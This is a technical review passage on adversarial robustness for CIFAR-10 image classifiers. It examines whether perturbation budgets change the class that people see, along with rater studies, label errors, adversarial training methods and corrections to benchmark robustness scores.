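Their algorithm starts with a test digit and chooses another class for it to resemble. A 1, for example, always moves towards a 7 or a 4. The algorithm slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes the training digits of that class, picks a close match, and moves each pixel of the test digit towards it as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. As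 before, a label counted as changed only if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit.

| Budget, as a share of the range | Changed by the algorithm | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The hand edits show that very few digits keep their label at a budget of 0.4, but someone who looked only at the algorithm's images would have concluded that most do. The percentages don't apply to CIFAR-10, because these budgets are many times larger than 8/255 and the digits are much simpler than photographs. But the difference between the two columns shows that a search can miss most of the label changes a budget allows, even when it was designed to find them, and an attack designed to fool a network could miss more.

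Inspecting the images from one attack also doesn't establish whether perturbations made against another model preserve what the images show. Perturbing every test image once for each of the 98 robust models that Bunzel counted would produce 980,000 images, but only 98 from the ball around each test image.

### From raters to the oracle label

Researchers can only estimate the oracle label from the answers of the people they ask. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) measured how much people's answers vary on unperturbed images. Its dataset, CIFAR-10H, covers the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

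The researchers recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 200 images, 20 from every class. Participants clicked one of ten labels arranged around the picture, with no time limit. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check. The researchers discarded the answers of 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks, which left 511,400 answers, or about 51 for each image.

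Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree about labels, and because it includes some images close to the boundary between two classes. Both properties make it awkward for testing perturbations. If people are already divided over whether a photograph shows a deer or a horse, a very small change may alter which label most of them choose.

Careless clicks alone could explain why over a third of the images in CIFAR-10H received more than one label. If each of 51 people had a 1% chance of clicking the wrong label, 40% of the images would receive at least one wrong answer. The extra labels probably come from both scattered misclicks and real disagreement over a smaller number of hard images.

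Disagreements between raters and the official labels can hide label changes caused by an attack. Suppose raters misread 3% of clean images, well below the 9% in the crowd study by Sharif and colleagues, and an attack changes the class of another 0.5%. If one person labels each of the 10,000 perturbed images, about 350 answers will differ from the official label. The attack will have caused only about 50 of these, and one answer per image isn't enough to tell which ones.

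Having other people label the clean versions provides a baseline of about 300 errors. But if errors occur independently, the difference between the error counts for the clean and perturbed images has a standard deviation of about 25, so a true difference of 50 would be barely detectable. If the attack changed what only 0.1% of the images show, the expected difference would be 10, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

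Asking several people about each image removes most careless errors. If five raters each make independent errors on 3% of images, the majority will be wrong on only about 3 images in 10,000. Voting helps less when people disagree about what an image shows. If 60% of people would call a blurry picture a horse and 40% a dog, a majority of five raters will say "dog" 32% of the time. With 51 raters, this still happens about 7% of the time.

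The official labels contain errors as well. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used datasets with an algorithm that flags suspicious labels by comparing them with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 275 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged image and said whether it showed the official class, the class the algorithm suggested, both, or neither. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers chose the official class alone.

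By this rule, 54 labels were wrong, or 0.54% of the test set. For 18 of these images, most workers agreed with the algorithm's suggestion. For 4, most said that neither class fitted. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 32.

If the workers were right about the 18 images, the official labels of those images are wrong even without any perturbation. The assumption is then, strictly speaking, false for the test set as published. It can hold only for images whose official labels people already accept.

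The 0.54% figure is a lower bound, because nobody checked the other 9,725 images in this study. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes. The experts found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%. Hidden errors are probably much rarer in CIFAR-10, because it has ten broad classes rather than a thousand narrow ones. Even so, its known errors are five times as common as a label-change rate of 0.1%, and a researcher who relied on the official labels could easily count some of them as damage from the attack.

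### Why automatic checks do not solve the problem

If people can't inspect enough images, a program might do it for them. One idea is to replace the L∞ norm with a distance that reflects what people see. The program could then measure how far a perturbed image is from the original and report whether its class has changed. The ideal distance that Tramèr and colleagues define has to satisfy, for any images x, x₁ and x₂:

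dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

They call a distance with this property aligned with the oracle, and they prove that it is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. The proof needs only one stored picture of each class, ten in all for CIFAR-10. A new image gets the label of the stored picture closest to it. If the new image shows a ship, the stored ship is by definition closer than the other nine pictures, so the label is "ship". Such a distance would therefore label any image of the ten classes exactly as people would.

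The proof also works in the other direction. Given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned with the oracle. Anyone who could build either tool could therefore build the other, so finding a better distance does not avoid the problem of recognising what an image shows.

The same argument applies to a program that reports whether people would give any two images the same label. The program could again classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with the ten stored pictures.

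The proof concerns a perfect measure that works for every pair of images. A checker for the 8/255 budget has an easier task, because it has the original photograph and its label and only needs to decide whether the label still fits a nearby image. The proof doesn't rule out an imperfect but useful checker. However, the checker's error rate would have to be well below the rate of label changes it is meant to measure, even on images made to mislead networks.

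Ordinary classifiers do not meet this requirement, because attacks at 8/255 easily fool them. Robust models hold up better, but using the leading robust model to decide whether a perturbation changed an image's label would be circular. Every perturbation that fooled the model would count as a label change, so its mistakes would be counted as correct.

A high test score does not guarantee that a classifier judges correctly what images show, either. When Northcutt and colleagues compared 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers on the test images whose labels the workers had corrected, the small network VGG-11 agreed with the corrected labels more often than the larger VGG-19 did. There were only 18 such images, so this is weak evidence about CIFAR-10. But the researchers found the same pattern among 34 ImageNet classifiers on 1,428 corrected images, where the models that matched the wrong labels most often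 matched the corrected ones least often.

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, are more promising judges than CIFAR-10 classifiers because they learn from far more varied images. Bartoldson and colleagues used one, GPT-4, as their fourth rater. Today's models are much stronger, but perturbations can still mislead them. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) uses this weakness to catch students who copy homework answers from an AI assistant. It perturbs the pictures in multiple-choice questions by up to 16/255 so that assistants tend to choose a particular wrong answer while students can still solve the question.

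The researchers had no access to the inner workings of the commercial assistants, so they computed the perturbations on six smaller open models. They then tested them on six assistants, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. On questions that an assistant had answered correctly with the original picture, average accuracy with the perturbed picture was 90% to 96%, depending on the question set.

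Some of the errors would probably have occurred without the perturbations, because an assistant that answers a question correctly once may fail the next time. But on one of the three question sets, 94% of the errors were the exact wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance, a match too close for chance to produce. Where a perturbation worked, the assistant also tended to repeat the same wrong answer over 30 attempts, so having the same assistant judge an image several times and taking a vote would not remove the problem.

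If label changes at 8/255 are as rare as the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, an error rate of even a few per cent would be too high to measure them. The errors could also bias the result in either direction. If a perturbation fooled the judge in the same way as a classifier, the judge would report a label change where people see none. If the judge picked up traces of the original image too faint for people to see, it would miss changes that people do see.

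Checking the judge's answers against people's runs into the same sampling problem. Showing that a judge disagrees with people on fewer than 0.1% of perturbed images would take about 3,000 images with reliable human labels and no disagreements. The result would apply only to the kind of attack that produced those images.

A vision-language model would be more useful for choosing which images people should look at, as the algorithm of Northcutt and colleagues did for label errors. This would efficiently find label changes and disprove the assumption. It would not show that the unflagged images kept their labels. The expert review of ImageNet, for example, found many errors among the images the algorithm had not flagged.

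### What a sampled check can establish

Braun and colleagues also needed to know whether their perturbations had altered the questions for students, so they ran two checks with people. In the more direct one, three annotators compared the original and perturbed versions of all 300 pictures. The researchers randomised the order within each pair and did not tell the annotators which version was which, or which wrong answer each perturbation was meant to produce. For each pair, the annotators said whether both pictures contained the same content needed to answer the question.

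They answered "same" 92.8% of the time, "unsure" 5.2% and "different" 2.1%. Excluding the unsure answers, 97.8% of the judgements were "same", with a 95% confidence interval from 95.3% to 99.0%. The interval is about as wide as 300 independent judgements would give, which is sensible because three judgements of the same pair of pictures are not independent.

This is a much better check than a few pictures in a figure, because the annotators did not know which version was the original, they judged every picture in the study, and the interval shows how uncertain the result is. It supports the conclusion that this attack at 16/255 left the relevant content intact in the large majority of these pictures. The perturbations were not especially small, and they changed the average colour value by 11 of the 16 permitted steps.

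However, the 97.8% rate excludes unsure answers, which removes the cases that are hardest to classify. An image that leaves people unsure may be invalid for a benchmark, and counting those answers as failures would lower the rate to 92.8%.

In the other check, five researchers with teaching experience estimated how students would answer each question. Each saw only one version of the picture, original or perturbed. On average, their estimates of how likely students were to choose the designated wrong answer were 2.75 percentage points higher for perturbed pictures. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 3.9 points, within the 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter.

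That is reassuring about the questions as a group, but an average can hide large changes to a few pictures. An average shift of 3 points could come from a 3-point shift on every question, which would leave every picture usable, or from a 60-point shift on one question in twenty, which would not.

Neither result shows how many CIFAR-10 images keep their label at 16/255. The questions used ordinary diagrams and photographs, where a shape usually covers many more pixels than in an image 32 pixels wide. The perturbations came from general-purpose vision-language models, while the CIFAR-10 images most likely to change class come from attacks on adversarially trained classifiers. The annotators judged whether a particular question was still answerable, which can remain true after a diagram loses a lot of detail. They also saw the original beside the perturbed version, which made the perturbed version's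 content easier to recognise.

CIFAR-10H is a practical model for a study of CIFAR-10 itself. Researchers could perturb every test image once and collect about 50 labels for each from people who have not seen the originals. They could compare these with the existing labels for the clean images, although a small new group would need to label clean images to check that today's raters behave like those of 2019. At the rate Peterson and colleagues paid, $1.50 for 200 labels, paying participants in the main study would cost just under $4,000. That would test one attack on one model, with enough raters to settle all but the closest cases.

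## Training on perturbed images that may have changed class

Adversarial training perturbs every training image again on each pass through the data, whereas a benchmark attacks each test image once per model. Over 100 passes, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images become five million perturbed ones, all with the labels of their originals. If a perturbation changes an image of a horse into an image of a dog, the model trains on a dog labelled "horse".

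If a perturbed picture looks like a dog to people but is still labelled horse, training penalises the model for predicting dog. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. If the model assigns 80% to dog and 20% to horse, its loss on this picture is 1.61. If it assigns 80% to horse, the loss is 0.22. PGD tends to find such pictures because it searches for the image with the highest loss within the perturbation limit. The more closely a model's predictions match what people see, the more likely it is that this image no longer fits its label.

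In their one example, Bartoldson and colleagues ran the ten-step PGD attack from their training procedure on the photograph of a horse that AutoAttack had turned into a dog. They say the result looks like a horse, a dog or a blend of the two. They call their results on training attacks preliminary, and suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from the benchmark. The photograph comes from the test set, so the example shows that a training attack can make an image's class unclear, but not how often this happens during training. Invalid images are probably rarer early in training, when the model is not yet robust and perturbations against it still look like noise.

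### Label noise and robust overfitting

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that robust overfitting occurs because perturbed images keep the labels of the originals. Robust overfitting is the fall in robust accuracy on test images when adversarial training goes on for too long. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose by about two points.

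They treat the true label of an image as a probability distribution over the classes. One can think of it as the answers that a large crowd would give. The label noise in a training set is the share of images whose assigned label differs from a label drawn at random from this distribution. Apart from a small sampling error, it is at least the average of

½ × Σ over k of | assigned probability of class k − true probability of class k |

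Suppose 90% of people would call a perturbed image a horse and 10% would call it a dog. The assigned label is 100% horse, so the total variation distance between the assigned label and people's answers is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If every training image were like this one, at least 10% of the labels would count as noise.

Label noise in this sense is much broader than label change. In the example, the oracle label of every image is still "horse", and a benchmark could fairly use it. A perturbation budget can therefore produce a lot of label noise without changing any image's oracle label.

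Dong and colleagues also prove that perturbations create noise. With the sampling term left out, their lower bound is

noise ≥ (ε/2) × (1 − q) × (σ_m / L) − (ε²/4) × σ_M

Here q is the average probability of the correct label on unperturbed images, L limits how fast that probability changes as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature inside the ball. If everyone agrees on the label of every unperturbed image, q is 1, the first term disappears, and the theorem no longer guarantees any noise. The theorem assumes an attack on an ideal classifier that outputs the true probabilities.

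To extend the result to real networks, the researchers show that an adversarially trained network approximates the true probabilities if each ball of roughly the budget's size contains many training images. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition. When Yang and colleagues gave the training images random labels, the closest pair with different labels was still 32 steps apart, so at 8/255 almost every image needs its own ball. The bound on the approximation error then exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions. Larger balls reduce this part of the error but increase another.

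The experiments are more persuasive. Dong and colleagues used a robust model to perturb each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. It overfitted badly at large budgets such as 16/255. Networks trained on the unperturbed images, or on images with Gaussian noise of size 80/255, did not. Adversarial perturbations therefore cause overfitting even when they stay fixed during training, and noise alone does not explain it.

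Robust overfitting also depends on the perturbation budget. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports none at small budgets. It also finds that different models do poorly on the same training images, which suggests that the images themselves are difficult. Dong and colleagues found less overfitting at 8/255 when they trained only on the images that a group of models classified most confidently.

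These results are what we would expect if perturbations made labels wrong, but they don't show that people would reject the labels. A perturbation of a horse image can add dog features that a network detects but people do not. Training the network to classify that image as a horse then creates the same conflict as training it to memorise a wrong label, even though everyone still sees a horse.

Wrong labels would be a serious problem if they were common, because they seem to damage robustness more than accuracy. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), researchers gave some training images random labels and let networks memorise those labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, and much faster than error on unperturbed test images. The labels in that experiment were wrong from the start, so it doesn't show whether perturbations make correct labels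 wrong.

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to soften the labels. They first train a robust model, then train a second one with the target

λ × f(x′; T) + (1 − λ) × original label

where f(x′; T) is the first model's prediction for the perturbed image. The temperature T makes this prediction less confident if it is above 1. Their method chose T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. If the first model's softened prediction is 55% horse and 45% dog, the target becomes 64% horse and 36% dog.

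Final robust accuracy rose from 41.42% to 48.80%, and peak robust accuracy from 47.35% to 49.05%. The remedy therefore prevents most of the late decline, but it adds less than two points over stopping training at the peak. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also connects robust overfitting with noisy labels, and uses the model's predictions to build softer labels.

Softer labels also reduce overfitting in ordinary training, where no perturbation could have changed the class, so the improvement is weak evidence that the original labels were wrong for the perturbed images. Dong and colleagues collected no human labels for those images. They chose T and λ by how well the predictions fitted held-out perturbed images, presumably measured against the original labels, whose accuracy they question.

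### An attack with a smoothed loss

Lee and colleagues left the labels alone and changed the attack. Their method, semantics-preserving adversarial training, looks for the perturbation that maximises a label-smoothed loss:

L_LS(x) = − Σ over k of q_k × log p_k(x)

q_k = 1 − α for the original class, and α / (K − 1) for every other class

Here p_k(x) is the model's probability for class k, K is the number of classes, and α sets the amount of smoothing. Setting α = 0 gives the usual loss. Lee and colleagues use label smoothing to generate the perturbation, whereas it is normally used in the step that updates the model. In their version of standard adversarial training, the model is still trained to give the perturbed image its original label.

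A small calculation shows what smoothing does. An attack that raises this loss pushes the raw score of each class up or down in proportion to p_k − q_k. Take a picture of a ship and a model with three classes:

| | Ship | Airplane | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Push with α = 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Push with α = 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Push with α = 0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

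Without smoothing, the attack lowers the ship score and raises the airplane and truck scores. With α = 0.2, the push away from ship is a third as strong, the push towards airplane is half as strong, and the push towards truck disappears. With α = 0.4, the attack raises the ship score, because it pushes an image towards its own class whenever the model already gives that class a probability above 1 − α.

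Smoothing therefore protects the clearest images most. It gives the least protection to images that already resemble another class, although these are probably the easiest to turn into that class. For example, if the model gave ship a probability of only 0.5 and airplane 0.4, the attack with α = 0.2 would still push away from ship and towards airplane, with a strength of 0.3 in each case.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, combining it with two existing forms of adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Both penalise a model when an attack changes its prediction, but MART does so mostly on images that are hard for the model to classify.

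| Training method | Unperturbed images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.39% | 56.37% | 54.14% |
| TRADES | 85.97% | 57.32% | 54.38% |
| TRADES with smoothed attack, α = 0.1 | 84.60% | 58.22% | 54.97% |
| MART | 83.70% | 58.46% | 53.28% |
| MART with smoothed attack, α = 0.3 | 81.93% | 59.59% | 51.57% |

With TRADES and MART, accuracy against PGD rose by about one point, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 1.4 and 1.8 points respectively. The MART model also lost 1.7 points against the attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss. With 500,000 additional unlabelled images, the gains against PGD were at most half a point. Lee and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which would have shown whether robustness had improved overall.

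Even a reliable gain could have two causes. The smoothed attack may leave more of the original content in the training images, as Lee and colleagues believe, but it is also weaker. They found that an adversarially trained model's accuracy under the smoothed attack rose from 57.7% at α = 0.1 to 75.57% at α = 0.5. At α = 1, the model did better on attacked images than on unperturbed ones. Any weaker attack changes images less effectively, so it would tend to preserve content too, and it might make training easier for reasons unrelated to content.

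The TRADES result does not fit the content explanation well. TRADES normally generates perturbations with a different loss, which compares the model's predictions on the original and perturbed images. On the same adversarially trained model, accuracy was 71.58% under that attack and 57.7% under the smoothed attack with α = 0.1, so the new attack was stronger, at least on a model that was already trained. By Lee and colleagues' reasoning, it should have preserved less content, yet robust accuracy rose. A stronger training attack would explain both the gain in robustness and the loss of clean accuracy.

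In a second experiment, they applied the method to standard adversarial training with a smaller network, ResNet-50. Here smoothing raised accuracy on unperturbed images, until training broke down at α = 1. Training with larger perturbations required more smoothing for the best robust accuracy: none at 4/255, α = 0.2 at 8/255 and α = 0.4 at 16/255.

Lee and colleagues infer that larger budgets alter more content and need more smoothing to compensate. That is plausible, but they tested all of these models at 8/255, so a model trained at 16/255 faced stronger attacks in training than in the test. Weakening the training attack could have helped by reducing this mismatch. Separating the two explanations would require two attacks that fool the model equally often, with people judging which leaves the labels intact.

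### Training at 16/255 with two kinds of sample

Addepalli and colleagues wanted robustness at 16/255, where they thought some perturbed images keep their class and others partly lose it. Simply raising the budget in training works badly:

| Training method | Training budget | Unperturbed images | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
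| Standard adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |

They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict in the training goal, since the model must still classify a frog as a frog when the perturbation makes it look partly like a deer. The conflict may contribute, but a larger budget would make training harder even if every image kept its class, because the model has to stop using any feature that the attacker can reverse, including some that are useful on unperturbed photographs. TRADES even became less robust at 16/255 after training at that budget, which suggests that the training itself went wrong.

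Training with a gentler attack recovers some of the lost accuracy. Friendly adversarial training, an earlier method that limits how far the attack continues after the model makes a mistake, reached 75.27% accuracy on unperturbed images at a training budget of 16/255. This was ten points higher than standard adversarial training, and robustness at 8/255 was slightly better. As with smoothing, the gentler attack probably also preserves more of the images' content.

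The method of Addepalli and colleagues, oracle-aligned adversarial training, divides the ball around each photograph into two sets. Oracle-invariant images keep the class that people gave the original, and oracle-sensitive images do not:

OI(x) = { x′ in the ball : O(x′) = O(x) }

OS(x) = { x′ in the ball : O(x′) ≠ O(x) }

An ideal model would keep its answer on the first set of images and change its answer to match people's on the second. Where people can't name a class, any answer would be acceptable. People can't label every image during training, so the researchers use two attacks and expect each to produce one kind of image.

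To make oracle-invariant images, the attack maximises the usual loss minus a penalty for visible change. The penalty uses LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by a neural network's responses to them. The network here is an averaged copy of the model in training. The model then learns to give the perturbed image the same prediction as the original.

For oracle-sensitive images, they run PGD without the penalty. They find a perturbation at a reference budget at least as large as 16/255, then cut it back to the current training budget. The target for the resulting image is a mixture:

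target = α × f(original) + (1 − α) × f(image at the reference budget)

Suppose the model gives the original photograph 90% frog and 5% deer, and the version at the reference budget 30% frog and 60% deer. With α = 0.8, the target is 78% frog and 16% deer. The model may move part of the way towards deer without a penalty. (This α is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with label smoothing.)

The training target here uses the model's own prediction as a substitute for people's judgment of what the image shows. This is sensible if the attack has added a visible deer, but if it has only fooled the model, the target rewards the model for part of its mistake. The training attack cannot distinguish these cases, and Addepalli and colleagues collected no human labels to measure how often each occurs.

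The two kinds of sample also appear only late in training. The perturbation budget starts at 4/255 and rises to 16/255. Until it reaches 12/255, the model's prediction for a perturbed image has to match its prediction for the original photograph, whatever the perturbed image shows. The method therefore does nothing about the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues later found at 8/255.

The researchers aimed for high accuracy on unperturbed images, robustness to every attack at 8/255, and robustness to oracle-invariant images at 16/255. They measured robustness at 8/255 with strong attacks, including AutoAttack. At 16/255, they combined Square Attack and RayS, which use no gradients, because they expected such attacks to leave the class intact. The baseline, AWP, also perturbs the model's parameters during training.

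| Network and method | Unperturbed images | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Square and RayS at 16/255 | AutoAttack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
| ResNet-18, oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| WideResNet-34-10, oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |

These are clear improvements, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the method also raises the budget gradually, averages the model's parameters and uses larger parameter perturbations, so these results alone don't show how much the two kinds of sample contribute.

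Addepalli and colleagues tested this by removing the LPIPS penalty and setting α to 1, which makes the method similar to standard adversarial training. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, and accuracy under a gradient attack at 8/255 fell from 51.40% to 50.49%, but accuracy under Square Attack at 16/255 rose from 31.16% to 32.01%. The oracle-aware parts thus preserve clean accuracy but slightly reduce robustness to Square Attack, which the researchers chose to represent label-preserving changes. On the larger network, where they removed only the penalty, Square Attack accuracy barely changed.

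Another result fits their account better. The advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast test images, which should keep their class more often at large budgets. This is indirect evidence that the model gained robustness on images that keep their class, although high-contrast images may also be easier to defend for other reasons.

### A separate budget for each image

If ε*(x), the smallest perturbation that changes what people see, differs between photographs, an obvious remedy is to give each photograph its own budget. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) does this after using one budget for all images during the first ten or so passes through CIFAR-10. If PGD then finds a misclassified image within photograph i's budget, ε_i, the method reduces ε_i by a fixed step γ. If the attack fails, the method increases ε_i.

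The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes the aim as the largest budget for which every image in the ball has the same class. But the rule uses the class the model predicts, not the class people see. If harmless speckle changes the model's prediction, the budget shrinks even though the label is still correct. If a perturbed horse looks like a dog to people but the model still predicts "horse", the attack counts as a failure and the budget grows when it should shrink.

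Max-margin training, or MMA, measures how far each photograph is from the point where the model changes its answer. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) gives its goal as

min over θ of { Σ over correct images of max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) + β × Σ over misclassified images of L(θ, x, y) }

Here d(x, y) is the distance from x to the nearest misclassified image, which the method estimates with PGD, and β sets how much weight mistakes get. If d_max is 12 steps, a photograph with a distance of 5 steps adds 7 to the total, and one with a distance of 14 adds nothing.

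The cap d_max is still the same for every photograph. If people lose sight of a faint bird after 6 steps, enlarging its margin still adds to the total until the margin reaches 12, so training rewards the model for answering "bird" when no bird is visible. A small margin may keep the perturbation small at first, but training aims to enlarge that margin.

According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), MMA was no more robust than standard adversarial training under strong attacks such as AutoAttack. That paper's own method gives larger budgets to images that the model already classifies robustly, so the model again determines the budgets. Customized adversarial training, which the survey also covers, sets individual budgets too, but it also gives images less certain labels, which at least allows for ambiguity in a heavily perturbed image.

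Even a separate budget for each image would set the same limit for every direction of change. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* concludes that direction matters as much as length. It shows a ship that one could mistake for a car at first glance after a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.12, and a horse that is still plainly a horse at 1.2. These are two different photographs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction. However, a budget small enough for the worst direction would also exclude many larger changes in other directions that a model should resist.

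In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues instead lowered the perturbation budget for their whole dataset of kidney cell images. This reduces the risk of wrong labels, but by an unknown amount, because they did not measure how large a perturbation has to be to change people's answers.

### Leaving salient regions unperturbed

Redgrave and Czajka kept the budget at 8/255 but stopped the training attack from touching the parts of an image that matter most. Their method uses a map M with a 1 for every colour value to protect and a 0 for the rest, and multiplies the perturbation δ by 1 − M:

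δ′ = δ × (1 − M)

The CIFAR-10 maps are based on how strongly each colour value affects the output of an adversarially trained network. They protect the smallest set of values that together account for at least half of the total effect. If five values had effects of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first two would be protected. In the test, the attacker could change every value, including the protected ones.

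Even if the map covers the whole object, the label may no longer fit, because the attacker can still move the background by 8 steps and hide an object that differs from the background by 8 steps or less. The maps also protect what a network relies on, so they may leave out part of what people use to recognize the object.

The results, averaged over five runs and measured with AutoAttack, differ sharply between two networks:

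| Network and training method | Unperturbed images | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 74.39% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| ResNet-18, PART | 79.99% | 58.80% | 34.89% |
| ResNet-18, salient regions protected | 82.34% | 60.15% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet-34, standard adversarial training | 83.85% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet-34, PART | 78.48% | 57.21% | 33.84% |
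| WideResNet-34, salient regions protected | 86.07% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

Protecting salient regions improved every score on the smaller network. On the larger one, it raised accuracy on unperturbed images by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 9 points. The gain on the smaller network is also not very impressive, because its baseline of 28.40% is very low. Dong and colleagues' closely related network scored 41.42% under AutoAttack even after overfitting.

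PART, a method from 2024, does nearly the opposite of the method that protects salient regions. It reduces the budget for pixels outside the important regions, so more of the change falls on the object. On ResNet-18 at 8/255, PART scored 34.89%, almost the same as the other method's 35.10%. It should have done much worse if preserving the object's appearance were the main reason for the gain there. Both methods restrict the training attack, and on the larger network both fell well below standard adversarial training at 8/255.

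Redgrave and Czajka did not ask participants in their human trial about classes. The direct way to learn whether the maps preserve labels would be to have people label the CIFAR-10 training images with and without the protected regions, but nobody did this.

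## What label changes do to robustness scores and certificates

A wrong label in training can make a model worse, while a wrong label in a test makes its score misleading. Tramèr and colleagues define robust error by the original label y:

reported error = E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]

Here f(x + δ) is the model's answer, and 1{ } is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. A photograph counts as an error if the model answers anything other than y somewhere in its ball. But the goal they set for a robust classifier is to agree with people on every image that people can assign to a class. In the same notation, that is

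intended error = E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε with O(x + δ) ≠ ⊥ of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ) } ]

If no perturbation within the budget changes what people see, the two errors are equal. If some do, there are two ways to miscount. Take a perturbed photograph of a horse:

| Model's answer | People see a horse | People see a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Right by both measures | False success |
| Dog | Wrong by both measures | False failure |
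| Frog | Wrong by both measures | Wrong by both measures |

When a perturbation changes the class an image shows, scoring against the original label counts a false failure if the model's prediction changes to the new class and a false success if it stays the same. An image that produces a false success is called an invariance adversarial example. If people can't name any class in the perturbed image, the original label no longer describes it, so a failure counted there is also false.

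Suppose that for 3% of photographs, the perturbation ball contains an image that people would label differently from the original. Robust accuracy requires a model to keep the original label throughout the ball, so a model that always agreed with people would score at most 97%. To score 100%, a model would have to disagree with people about at least one image in each of those balls.

### The recomputed CIFAR-10 score

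Bartoldson and colleagues corrected their model's score at 8/255 for false failures. Their raters had found 727 invalid images among the 2,629 that defeated the model, and they dropped the corresponding photographs from the test:

7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71%

7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

Dropping these invalid images also raises the estimate of average human accuracy, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the model is still about 17 points behind people. The invalid images account for much of the gap between human accuracy and 100%, but hardly any of the gap between the model and people.

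One could also keep all 10,000 photographs and change how the 727 count:

| Treatment of the 727 invalid images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count all as failures, as the benchmark does | 73.71% |
| Count the 284 or so deceptive ones as successes | 76.55% |
| Drop all 727 photographs | 79.49% |
| Count all as successes | 80.98% |

On the deceptive images, the model gave the same answer as most of the raters, so it was right about those images by the intended measure. But that measure covers every perturbation in the ball, and AutoAttack needs only one misclassified image per photograph. If that image is invalid, a different perturbation might have fooled the model while people still saw the original object.

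Gaziv and colleagues found, on larger photographs, that it typically took a perturbation about twice as large to disrupt people's perception as to disrupt a robust network. If the same is true here, the model often switches from "horse" to "dog" before people do, and a smaller version of the perturbation would be a real failure because it would fool the model but not people. Some of the 727 images may also be among the 632 that the model misclassified without any attack. For both reasons, the corrected figure of 79.49% could be too high. Bartoldson and colleagues could check by shrinking each of the 727 perturbations until it only just fools the model, then asking people what they see.

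### A correction that only goes up

Bartoldson and colleagues inspected only the model's failures. Removing a failure from the test raises the score, so their correction could not have lowered it, whatever the raters answered.

False successes, where the model keeps its answer although the image has changed class, would lower the corrected score. The raters saw none of the 7,371 attacked images on which the model kept its answer. If people saw another class in about 536 of them (7.3%), counting these as errors would bring the corrected score back down to 73.71%. The real share is probably lower, because these are the images on which AutoAttack failed to change the model's answer, but no published study seems to have measured it.

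The list of 727 dropped photographs is also suitable only for scoring the newer model. Every photograph on it is one that model failed on, so dropping them all can only widen its lead over other models. Bartoldson and colleagues give 70.69% as the score of an earlier leading model, 3.0 points behind the newer one. Even if the earlier model had failed on all 727 dropped photographs, its score on the remaining 9,273 would rise only to 76.23%, and the gap would grow to 3.3 points. If it had classified 127 of the dropped photographs correctly under attack, its score would be 74.86% and the gap 4.6 points.

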